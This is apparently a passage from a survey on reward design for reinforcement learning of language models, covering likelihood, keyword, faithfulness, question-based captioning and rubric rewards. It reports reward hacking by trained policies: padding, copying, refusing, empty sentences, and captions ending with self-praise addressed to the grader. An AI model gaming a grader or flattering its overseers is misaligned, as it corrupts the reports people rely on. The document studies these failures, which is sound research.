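Averaging the token probabilities limits how much one unlikely token can change the reward. Suppose a reference has three tokens, and their probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Multiplying the probabilities to get the probability of the whole sequence, as the earlier method VeriFree does, gives 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference caused by the first token alone. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with this product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics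 questions, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with the probability reward on 77,000 of General-Reasoner's non-mathematical questions raised its average over seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6. A rule-based verifier on the same questions reached 52.6, General-Reasoner's trained verifier 52.0 and VeriFree 49.4. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probability reward had a larger lead over the rule-based verifier, 42.3 against 38.5. When people marked sampled answers to 50 of the general questions as right or wrong, the probability reward separated right answers from wrong ones better than either kind of verifier.

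These are good results, but all the benchmarks have definite answers. The reward also doesn't depend on the answer the policy wrote, because the program replaces it before scoring. This does little harm when the answer is a number that follows from the reasoning. In summarisation, the answer is what matters, and two very different summaries written after the same notes would get the same reward.

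### What happens with long references

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested several rewards of this kind on longer texts. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with short answers, on mathematical proofs, and on Alpaca, a collection of general requests with mostly long answers. One of the rewards was the logarithm of the reference's probability:

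$$r=\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the model finds the reference answers, so lower is better.

| Training | Correct on MATH | Perplexity on Alpaca | Reasoning length on Alpaca (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 3.85 | 134 |
| Ordinary right/wrong reward | 42.7% | – | – |
| Probability of the whole reference | 44.2% | 4.84 | 59 |
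| Average token probability | 44.0% | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 2.56 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference, no reasoning | 14.4% | 2.56 | 5 |

On short answers, all the likelihood rewards did about as well as a correctness check. On long ones, the probability of the whole reference was useless as a reward. A perplexity of 3.85 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.26, so a 100-token reference has a probability of roughly $10^{-59}$, and differences between numbers that small give the policy almost nothing to learn from. The logarithm of that probability is about −135, an ordinary number that training can improve.

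However, the log-probability reward only matched fine-tuning, and it got there by nearly eliminating the reasoning. (The five tokens in the last row are just formatting.) The mathematics explains how this can happen. Because the reward itself depends on the policy's parameters, its gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

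The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the reference more likely, and the second is ordinary imitation of the reference. At the start, longer reasoning went with lower rewards, so the first part shortened the reasoning, and after that only imitation was left.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the reasoning long by using a stronger KL penalty or penalising short reasoning, but performance got worse. They note that another team, which trained about ten times as long with a related reward, eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, so the result might change with more computing power. It also measures only how well a model predicts the reference, not whether anyone would prefer its writing.

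Later work has kept mostly to short answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, uses the log-probability of a final answer in a box.

Rewards computed from a reference text at least tie the policy to a text it can't change. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) instead tested a bonus based on the likelihood that the starting model assigned to the policy's own response, added whenever the response passed the verifier. The policy learned to repeat itself, since repetitive text is predictable. Average response length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

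### Keywords in order, plus style checks

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, go back to matching words, but only the ones that matter. They call the method RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini prepares the material for each prompt:

1. It writes reference answers, three per prompt.
2. It lists the key points that an answer must cover.
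3. For each key point, it picks out keywords or very short phrases from the reference. Together they make up about 15% of the text.
4. It writes three to six small Python programs that check style, such as length, number of paragraphs and use of headings, and gives each a weight.

During training, no model has to judge anything. For each key point $m$, a program finds the keywords in the reference and in the output, in order and with repeats. If these lists are $K_m(y^*)$ and $K_m(y)$, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence common to both, the content reward over $M$ key points is

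$$r_c=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}\big(K_m(y^*),K_m(y)\big)}{\max\big(|K_m(y^*)|,\,|K_m(y)|\big)}$$

For each key point, the output gets its best score over the three references. The style reward is the total weight of the checks the output passes, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Suppose the reference for the bus report is "Free buses raised passenger numbers by 18% but ran £400,000 over budget", with "passenger numbers" and "18%" as keywords for one key point and "£400,000" and "over budget" for the other. A summary that reverses the order of the two points still gets full marks for content, whereas it would lose marks under ROUGE-L. Repeating "passenger numbers" and "18%" halves the score for that point, because the score is divided by the length of the longer list. But the false summary "Passenger numbers fell by 18%, and the scheme ran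 £400,000 over budget" also gets full marks, and it would still score 0.83 if GPT-4o-mini had added "raised" to the keywords.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 general requests and tested on five benchmarks of chat and instruction-following. None of them is a summarisation benchmark. These are the averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
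| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| BLEU (word overlap, from translation research) | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Rubric, marked by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR did best with every model, but not by much. With the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly three quarters of its lead over the reward model came from two benchmarks that test whether outputs follow explicit instructions, such as rules about format. The style checks reward something close to this. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 (25.1 against 23.7). RLPR did only a little better than fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts, which is consistent with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' findings on long answers.

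Performance depended heavily on the details of the matching. When the reward was just the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the output, the policy wrote very long answers to fit them all in, and the average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 reached with no content reward. Removing the style checks lowered the average by less than three points, and using one reference instead of three lowered it by only 0.4.

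GPT-4o-mini's part of the method cost only about $21, and scoring added 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

### Coverage, length and faithfulness

Several recent projects train summarisers with GRPO or similar algorithms. They usually combine a few rewards, because each one alone has an obvious shortcut that lets a model score well without summarising well.

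*MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) summarises long documents with pictures. Half of its reward is for covering keywords from the source, 20% is for matching the images, and ROUGE and length get 15% each. Keyword coverage has the largest weight because missing information was the most common failure in early tests. Length is included because reinforcement learning tended to make the summaries longer. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) similarly combines a reward for covering the right topics with one for length.

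*SUMONE* (2026) uses the source text as the reference instead of a reference summary. It hides parts of the source, asks a second model to reconstruct them from the summary, and has a model judge compare the reconstruction with the hidden text. It again includes a length penalty, since the easiest way to help the second model is to leave nothing out of the summary.

Length penalties have side effects. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) trained a model to shorten job descriptions for a search engine. One version of the penalty applied only to summaries longer than a third of the original. As the team gave it more weight, the summaries shrank well below that limit, probably because staying far below it was the safest way to avoid the penalty. The extra shortening was useful for the search engine, and the team eventually chose a different penalty that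 cut descriptions by 93% while keeping the loss in ranking quality within 2%. Summaries this short might well leave out details that a human reader would want.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a summariser to condense one model's reasoning so that another can continue from it. A version trained for brevity kept to its token budget almost perfectly, with a median of 139 tokens, but the accuracy of the final answers dropped sharply. The full reward, which also measures whether the second model continues much as it would have from the complete reasoning, avoided this drop.

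**Faithfulness.** A factual-consistency reward checks whether the source supports each sentence of an output. The false bus summary would fail such a check, so this looks like the natural repair for ROUGE. The best evidence on training against one comes from long answers based on retrieved documents, a task very close to summarisation. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that every policy trained on the reward alone raised its score by a shortcut:

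- Some copied. In one setting, copied text made up more than 70% of the answers by the middle of training.
- With a penalty for copying, the policy began refusing to answer, and refusals reached 69% three quarters of the way through.
- Llama-3.1-8B settled on empty sentences such as "A film was made." This earned 99.8 out of 100 for faithfulness, while the score for containing the expected answer was 0.5.

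All three are faithful to the source, so the grading was correct but incomplete. The paper's own method rewards supported sentences that the policy wrote itself, and it reduced copying and refusals within the first quarter of training.

### What a reference fixes and what it forbids

A reference reflects somebody's decision about what matters, which a factual check lacks. A true but empty sentence such as "The council published a report on buses" shares almost nothing with a decent reference. Combining the two should therefore work better than using either alone, because the factual check would catch a false sentence such as "Free buses cut passenger numbers", and comparison with the reference would catch the empty one.

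The cost is that one writer's decision becomes the standard for everyone. Suppose 60% of writers would summarise the bus report by its passenger numbers and 40% by its overspend. A policy that maximises expected overlap with a randomly chosen writer's summary should always write about passengers. The same goes for a reward based on the probability of the whole reference. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the passenger summary, the expected reward is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1$. With the log-probability it is

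$$0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p=0.6$, so the policy would keep both summaries in their original proportions. This is an argument for log-probabilities where several different outputs are acceptable, although the policy then also reproduces the writers' bad habits in proportion.

The loss of variety may be modest when the comparison with the reference is loose. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each test prompt, and the RLVRR policy's responses varied about as much as those of the policy trained with a reward model. This measures variety in wording, though, and is only weak evidence of whether the policy would still choose different facts.

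### Can a model surpass the writer of its references?

Any reward that measures similarity to a single reference is highest for a copy of that reference, so even a better summary scores lower. This is a serious limitation because many references are poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated the first three sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles above the reference summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Correcting for length reduced the gap but didn't close it. They examined 20 cases where the reference was rated much lower. In 13 it left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who could already see the headline.

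Yet a model trained to imitate such writers can do better than they do. In the same tests, T5, a model fine-tuned on these references, scored 5.92 with summaries of almost the same length. This is probably because writers make different mistakes, and a model that learns what thousands of summaries have in common won't reproduce most of the one-off errors. T5 also copied far more from the articles than the human writers did, which left it less room to invent things. But the model will still learn errors that the writers share, so if every writer leaves out the cost of a scheme, the model will too.

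A looser comparison with the reference gives the policy more room to improve on it. RLVRR's keywords cover about 15% of the reference, so the policy can improve the rest without losing reward, and RLVRR beat fine-tuning on the same number of examples. The published comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show whether the policy beat GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the references. The limit set by the reference hardly matters for questions with definite answers. A reference answer of 77 can't be improved on, and RLPR lets the policy find better reasoning than whoever wrote the answer.

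Preference rewards have no such ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues normalised their reward model so that the reference summaries scored zero on average, and a policy could score as far above that as the reward model allowed. This let their policy write better summaries than the people who wrote the references, but it also led an over-optimised policy to write garbled words such as "postponees".

Another option is to improve the reference during training. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) has the starting model combine several of the policy's attempts into a new reference, then turns that reference into yes-or-no criteria for scoring each attempt. The new reference can be better than any single attempt if different attempts get different things right, but it will probably contain any error they all share.

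## Rewards from a stand-in question with a known answer, with captioning as the test

Comparing an output with a reference text holds the policy to one writer's choices. Developers can instead test what a reader can do with the output. The photograph of the fruit stall has no single right caption, but the question "What colour is the woman's coat?" has a right answer, and a reader who can't see the photograph will get it right if the caption mentions a yellow raincoat. A program can mark the reader's answers, and the score can serve as the caption's reward.

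### From matching captions to using them

Captioning researchers took up reinforcement learning early, at first with rewards that compared captions to human-written references. In 2017, Rennie and colleagues trained captioning models with CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr scores a caption by the short word sequences it shares with several human captions of the same image, giving more weight to rare sequences. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rewards then became standard. Using several references makes CIDEr less strict than ROUGE with a single reference, but a true detail that no annotator mentioned still adds nothing to the score.

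Fisch and colleagues were already rewarding captions for helping to answer questions in 2020. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, brought the idea into RLVR. Their policy is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, and they train it with GRPO and a KL penalty. The reward works as follows:

1. The policy looks at an image and writes a group of captions.
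2. For each caption, a program draws $N$ multiple-choice questions from a stored set about that image and shuffles the answer options.
3. A second model, the reader, answers the questions. It is a text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so it has only the caption to go on.
4. The program compares the answers with the key.

If question $q_k$ has the answer $a_k$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the reader, the reward for caption $c$ is the share of right answers:

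$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{M}(c,\ \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k))=a_k\big]$$

Shuffling the options matters because small models tend to favour certain positions. Captioners trained with four draws per caption, which gave the program more chances to shuffle, averaged 48.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 47.3 for those trained with one draw.

A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the questions and answers, five pairs per image. Some questions, such as the colour of a banana, can be answered without seeing the image. To remove these, the team had a 3-billion-parameter vision model try each question four times with the image and four times without. They kept the questions that it usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. When they trained on the rejected questions instead, the average score fell by 1.1 points.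 Xing and colleagues think the drop was small because their strict filter rejected many questions that gave little hint of the answer.

The policy never sees the questions, so its safest strategy is to write captions that cover anything they might be about. This is probably why training needs so few questions. With one question for each of 20,000 images, the average on the five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and a second question per image added only half a point.

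### Level with a model 24 times its size

For the main evaluation, Xing and colleagues had each model caption the images from 11 benchmarks, then had a text-only model answer the benchmark questions from the captions. The table shows results for two benchmarks of charts and infographics, two broader ones, and the average over all 11. The two judge rewards replaced the questions with a model's grade of the caption.

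| Captioner | Training reward | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | MMMU | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | None | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 35.1 | 39.9 |
| 3B | Judge (UnifiedReward) | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| 3B | Judge (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 36.4 | 42.5 |
| 3B | CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 48.3 |
| 7B | None | 74.9 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 44.9 |
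| 72B | None | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 39.4 | 48.3 |

CapRL raised the small model's average by 8.4 points, to the level of the 72-billion-parameter model. About two thirds of the total gain came from four benchmarks of charts and infographics, where a caption can copy the numbers and labels. The gain was only three points on MMMU, whose university-level questions take more than a good description to answer.

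The tie with the larger model is less surprising given that the larger model wrote the questions and the answer key, so the policy was learning from it indirectly. The policy had also practised writing captions for a reader that would answer questions, while the larger model had no training for this test. The result shows that a small model can match a large one at this one job, which is useful for a team that wants to caption millions of images cheaply.

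### What happened with a judge instead

Both judge-trained captioners failed in obvious ways. UnifiedReward, a reward model for images and text, had learned from captions written for image generators, which are usually short and name only the main objects. It gave higher scores to shorter captions, so the policy's captions shrank during training until only ":description" remained. (The 38.4 in the table probably comes from an earlier checkpoint, since a reader given only that word could hardly have answered more than half of the ChartQA questions.) The second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave higher scores to long captions, so the policy learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality.

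A better-informed judge and stricter instructions didn't prevent this in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the policy described line charts. Their judge was a 14-billion-parameter model with access to the true numbers behind each chart. They instructed it to put accuracy first and not to reward length. After 410 steps, nearly every caption was getting the top grade, so the policy had nothing more to learn from the grades. By then the policy had learned that praising its own work raised its grades, and 99.9% of the final captions ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader. One included the claim that "all details are precise and complete". These paragraphs took up 43.8% of the text, up from 12.1% before training.

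These comparisons are somewhat unfair to judges in general. In the CapRL experiment, the question-based reward used information about each image from a 72-billion-parameter model, while the judges had only about 3 billion parameters. Training with the second judge also improved the average by 2.6 points, despite the padding. In a later experiment on video, a newer 4-billion-parameter judge produced more than half the gain that questions did.

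### Testing the captions another way

In both the reward and the main evaluation, a text-only model answers questions from a caption. The evaluation model is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. A high score could therefore mean that the policy has learned to write captions for this model or this kind of test.

Xing and colleagues ran another test that avoids most of this problem. Their trained captioner described 5 million images, and they used the captions in an extra stage of training for new vision-language models. These models then answered questions directly from images instead of from captions. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the average score over 12 benchmarks was 55.5 without the extra stage. It rose to 56.7 with a million captions from ShareGPT4V and to 57.1 with a million from DenseFusion, both widely used public datasets. A million CapRL captions raised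 it to 59.7, and 5 million raised it to 62.0. The datasets ranked the same way with two other model combinations.

The three sets of captions described different images, so the team repeated the comparison with the images held fixed. Replacing ShareGPT4V's captions with new ones from CapRL raised the average from 56.7 to 58.7, and replacing DenseFusion's raised it from 57.1 to 59.9. This is good evidence that CapRL's captions contain information other models can learn from.

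The comparison is weaker evidence for the reward itself, because the public datasets are older than the model CapRL started from and the comparison leaves out captions by that model before its training. Some of the two- or three-point gain may therefore come from a newer captioner rather than from the questions. The 12 benchmarks also consist largely of questions about images, with the biggest gains again on documents and infographics. Someone who wants captions to read, rather than to train a model on, might rank the datasets differently.

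### Whoever writes the questions decides what matters

Checking a letter against a key is objective, but the scores also depend on a subjective choice of questions. Suppose the stored questions about the market photograph are about the colour of the coat, the weather, the number of people and what the woman is handing over. The caption for the blind visitor would score well because it mentions the yellow raincoat, the rain, both people and the paper bag. The caption for the local newspaper, "A boy at the market's fruit stall, which closes for good on Saturday", answers none of them. If the questions were about the sign and the stall's future, the newspaper's caption would easily win.

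The policy can't know which set of questions it will face, so it learns to list everything in the scene. That suits Xing and colleagues, who want dense captions for training other models. It wouldn't suit a newspaper, and a blind person may not want to hear about every object in the background.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video, and its results clearly show the influence of the questions. Many of the questions are about when something happens, such as the time at which a man first opens a blue door, and another part of the reward checks that the timestamps are well formed. A 4-billion-parameter video model trained on the resulting captions averaged 45.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for one trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same videos. About four fifths of that gain came from three benchmarks that test whether a model can give the time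 of an event. On the other five, the gains were between one and four points.

A team can also write down its priorities and generate questions to match. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides a good video caption into six parts, including camera work and atmosphere, and covers them with about 41 questions per video. The reward is the average over the six parts, so atmosphere counts as much as the actions in the video. Equal weighting is reasonable for some purposes, but it is a judgment about quality that the team makes before any checking starts.

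### Errors that no question catches

A question-based reward detects what a caption leaves out much better than what it gets wrong. If the caption mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, and no question is about a dog, the reward stays the same. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to CapRL and similar methods in *VCap*.

The scoring can even encourage guesses. Suppose the policy can't quite read the sign and is only 40% sure that the day is Saturday. The reader must choose which of four days the stall will close. If the caption leaves the day out, the reader has to guess and is right about 25% of the time. If the caption states that it is Saturday, the reader is right 40% of the time. On average, training therefore favours captions that name the day, although 60% of them are false. A reward that scored a wrong answer below a reply that the caption doesn't give the answer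 would discourage such guesses, but CapRL gives both zero.

The available measurements fit this account. On a separate image benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that training raised the 3-billion-parameter captioner's coverage of the image from 59.3 to 73.7, well above the 69.7 of the 72-billion-parameter model. Its score for factuality barely moved, from 79.3 to 80.5, and stayed below the larger model's 83.8. On video, the captions got more complete and less precise:

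| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench (actions) | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench (objects) | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Recall is the share of the reference's details that the caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption's details that are scored as correct. Yang and colleagues point out that a long caption may contain true details that a shorter reference lacks, which would lower precision unfairly. They also acknowledge that some of the drop in precision comes from real mistakes.

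Lu and colleagues tested a CapRL captioner alongside other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with no caption training. When a text-only model answered questions from the captions, CapRL averaged 66.6 over four benchmarks and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 64.7. On a benchmark of factual accuracy, CapRL scored 63.8 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.3. A captioner can therefore lead on question answering while scoring much lower on factual accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that CapRL's training made it less accurate, because the two captioners started from different models.

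Lu and colleagues' own method, VCap, uses a vision model to compare the caption with a reference caption and settle each disagreement by looking at the image. The reward combines grades for completeness and correctness, plus a small one for writing quality. With all three, Qwen3-VL-8B's factuality score rose from 76.3 to 81.5. Without the correctness grade, coverage still rose from 71.3 to 73.3, but factuality ended at 76.0, about where it began. Rewarding completeness without correctness apparently does little for accuracy, even with this different kind of reward.

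Adding a factual check to the questions seems to help. In the six-part video method, questions and a length limit together raised the average score on a captioning benchmark from 50.5 to 53.2, and adding a check for contradictions raised it to 55.2. But that check uses a language model to compare the caption with a reference, so the method again needs both a judge and a reference text to catch what the questions miss.

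### Padding and the length penalty

CapRL's original reward doesn't penalize length, which encourages padding. When Yang and colleagues trained on video without limiting caption length, more than 30% of the captions grew so long that the software cut them off.

CapRL++ adds a reward for staying within a budget. For a caption of $\ell$ tokens,

$$R_{\mathrm{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \ell\le 2048\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\ell-2048}{1024} & 2048<\ell\le 3072\\[4pt] 0 & \ell>3072\end{cases}$$

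A caption of 2,560 tokens gets half of this reward. The penalty kept caption length stable and made sampling about 9% faster. Scores on several video benchmarks stayed about the same, so the extra text had evidently added very little information.

The 2,048-token limit is generous, though. In English, it allows roughly 1,500 words, or three pages, before the penalty starts. This prevents runaway length but gives the policy no incentive to leave out minor details. With a shorter limit, the policy would have to omit some details, and the reward from the questions would determine which ones it kept.

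### Picking the right chart out of a line-up

Good questions are hard to write for some kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues work on captions for time series, such as a year of river levels or a week of electricity demand. Their reward replaces many small questions with the single question of which of four series the caption describes.

The policy, again Qwen2.5-VL-3B, sees a line chart and writes a caption. The reader is a 14-billion-parameter text model that gets the caption and four candidate series as lists of numbers. To cancel out any preference for a position, the program asks four times and puts the true series in a different place each time. If $O_p$ is the list with the true series at position $p$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the reader, then

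$$R(c)=\frac{2}{4}\sum_{p=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{M}(c,O_p)=p\big]$$

The reward ranges from 0 to 2, and a blind guess earns 0.5 on average. Researchers had used a similar game with photographs since at least 2018, but they needed a separately trained model to match images with captions.

The test depends on the three wrong candidates being hard to rule out without the caption. Zhang and colleagues therefore use other real series of the same length, choosing those closest to the true series in mean, spread, minimum and maximum, and excluding any that share a long stretch with it. When the wrong candidates were instead made by shuffling, reversing or cutting up the true series, the reader picked the true one 72.5% of the time without reading the caption, presumably because the altered ones looked unnatural. An empty caption would then have earned most of the reward.

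Using real series chosen at random as the wrong answers also made the question too easy. When the candidates cover very different ranges, a caption can earn the full reward by giving only the rough level of the series. After training, the reader picked the right series about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for close alternatives, so choosing between the two runs by reward would have favored the one with worse captions. On average, those captions implied only 35.4% of the reference captions for the same charts, against 50.6% with close alternatives, and forecasts made from them had 21% more error.

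### Why the questions failed on time series

Zhang and colleagues compared their reward with a CapRL-style reward, a judge, and imitation of captions written by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In the table, the second and third columns show how often two readers that took no part in training picked the right series (chance is 25%). The fourth column shows how many of the reference captions the new caption implied. The last column shows a small model's error in rebuilding a stretch of electricity demand from the caption alone, so lower is better.

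| Captioner | Right series, BEDTime | Right series, CaTS-Bench | References implied, BEDTime | Rebuilding error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, untrained | 55.0% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 0.435 |
| 3B, imitation of the 72B model | 57.0% | 76.0% | 28.1% | 0.214 |
| 3B, questions | 44.8% | 59.9% | 28.6% | 0.261 |
| 3B, judge | 54.4% | 69.4% | 11.8% | 0.225 |
| 3B, line-up | 70.9% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 0.136 |
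| 72B, untrained | 60.5% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 0.199 |

The model trained with the line-up scored best on every measure, including the last two, which don't resemble its reward. It also beat the model that wrote the captions used as examples for imitation. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

The questions worked surprisingly badly as a reward. During training, the reader's accuracy on them rose from 28.7% to 61.9% on held-out charts, but the captions became worse than the untrained model's for identifying the series, a closely related task.

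The questions were mostly at fault. A vision model wrote about 95,000 of them, and when Zhang and colleagues checked them against the real numbers, only 27.9% were clear and had the right answer. Nearly all of those were about which of four time intervals something happened in. The team had told the model not to write questions about exact values, because the charts didn't label individual points. The policy learned to focus on times in its captions. One caption mentions 21 points in time and no values, while the line-up policy's caption for the same chart gives nine of each.

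This shows that a perfectly accurate answer key can still train a policy to write poor captions, because the check removed wrong answers but couldn't add missing questions. It isn't strong evidence against CapRL on photographs, where current models write much better questions.

The line-up also has limits. When the reader had 7 billion parameters or fewer, the trained model's captions implied no more of the references than the untrained model's did. Raising the number of candidates from four to eight made the task harder for the reader and increased forecasting error by 11%. The reward also doesn't penalize a false statement if the rest of the caption still lets the reader identify the right series. Zhang and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee that every statement is correct.

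The reward would also favour distinctive details over important ones. Suppose the market photograph were shown with three others of the same stall on the same rainy day, with the same sign, and only the market photograph included a crate of melons. A caption that mentioned the melons would let the reader pick the right picture, while one about the closure would leave the reader guessing.

### Does learning to choose teach a model to write?

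In both kinds of captioning reward, the policy writes the caption and something else answers the question. In VMR-RLVR, the multiple-choice method from Baidu, the policy itself answers the question by choosing the better of two responses from a preference dataset. Zhang and colleagues used about 20,000 such pairs and dropped those the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

To stop responses from becoming very short, they mixed in training with a reward model on 5% of a set of general prompts, about 1,000 in all, with a weight of 0.1. The comparison runs used the reward model on the full set of about 20,000 prompts. These are the averages over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and following instructions:

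| Starting model | Untrained | Reward model only | Choices plus some reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The mixture scored higher each time. For the first model, nearly half of the 3.29-point lead came from AlpacaEval 2. The two instruction-following benchmarks improved by about 1.3 points each. The responses were about as long as those from the reward-model run, so length doesn't explain the difference.

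It is less obvious why learning to choose between responses should help a model write them. The program rewards the model for choosing the correct letter, so training changes the probability of that letter and of the reasoning before it, but doesn't directly make good sentences in a reply more likely. Many people can recognise a good wedding speech without being able to write one. Any benefit has to come through what the two tasks share, which could be the reasoning if the model reasons before it answers. A model that has practised identifying why one response suits a request better than another may plan its own response more carefully.

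The results offer some support for this. The first two models in the table, which reason at length before answering, gained at least 2.3 points over the reward model, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't, gained only 0.5. The preference labels alone don't seem to be enough. When Zhang and colleagues trained the first model directly on the same kind of pairs, making the preferred responses more likely and the others less likely, it reached only 33.77.

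Some of the mixture's advantage may also come from using the reward model on far fewer prompts, since too much training with a reward model can do harm. In a run on the prompts from the preference pairs, training with the reward model lowered one instruction-following score from 72.6 to 67.3 and halved the score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. A run with the reward model on the same 1,000 prompts and no choices would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparisons don't include one, nor do they include benchmark scores for choices alone. The evidence that responses became short is also hard to interpret, because the published lengths come from the multiple-choice prompts, where a single letter is a complete reply.

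## Rewards from written criteria scored by a language model

A multiple-choice question can test whether a caption mentions a yellow raincoat, but not easily whether a reply to a worried patient is clear and suitably cautious. Developers can write such requirements as a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model decide whether an output meets each one. Even when the criteria are as specific as an answer key, the model can misjudge whether an output meets any of them.

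### From criteria to a score

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. As a training reward, a rubric works as follows:

1. Before training, an expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight for its importance.
2. The policy writes a group of outputs.
3. The judge reads each output and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the output meets it.
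4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the output met and divides by the total weight.
5. GRPO uses the result as the reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the score for $k$ criteria as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not.

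Suppose someone took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon and asks whether it is safe to have a cold-and-flu sachet at one o'clock. A short answer is, "No. The sachet probably contains paracetamol too, so wait until at least four o'clock." A long answer gives the same advice and adds two useful warnings, but includes the false claim that twelve tablets a day are safe, when the usual limit is eight. The weights below are from Gunjal and colleagues, who used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

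| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that the sachet probably contains paracetamol | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Advises waiting at least four hours between doses | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Advises checking the labels of other medicines | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Advises getting medical help after an overdose, even without symptoms | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids false statements about safe doses | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
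| Score | | 3.4/4.3 = 0.79 | 2.9/4.3 = 0.67 |

The judge has marked everything correctly, and the dangerous answer still wins, so GRPO would reinforce it over the short one.

The short answer would score higher if the last criterion weighed more than 1.4, but a longer answer could then outscore it by meeting a few more minor criteria. Some rubrics give faults negative weights and divide by the positive weights only. With a penalty of 0.9 for a false statement about doses, the scores would be 0.74 and 0.59. GRPO's advantages stay the same under this method, because it shifts and rescales every score for the prompt in the same way.

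A veto would work. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. The long answer would then score zero, but so would a good answer that the judge wrongly faulted. If no criterion covers doses, the long answer would get full marks under any weighting or veto.

### Rubrics as Rewards

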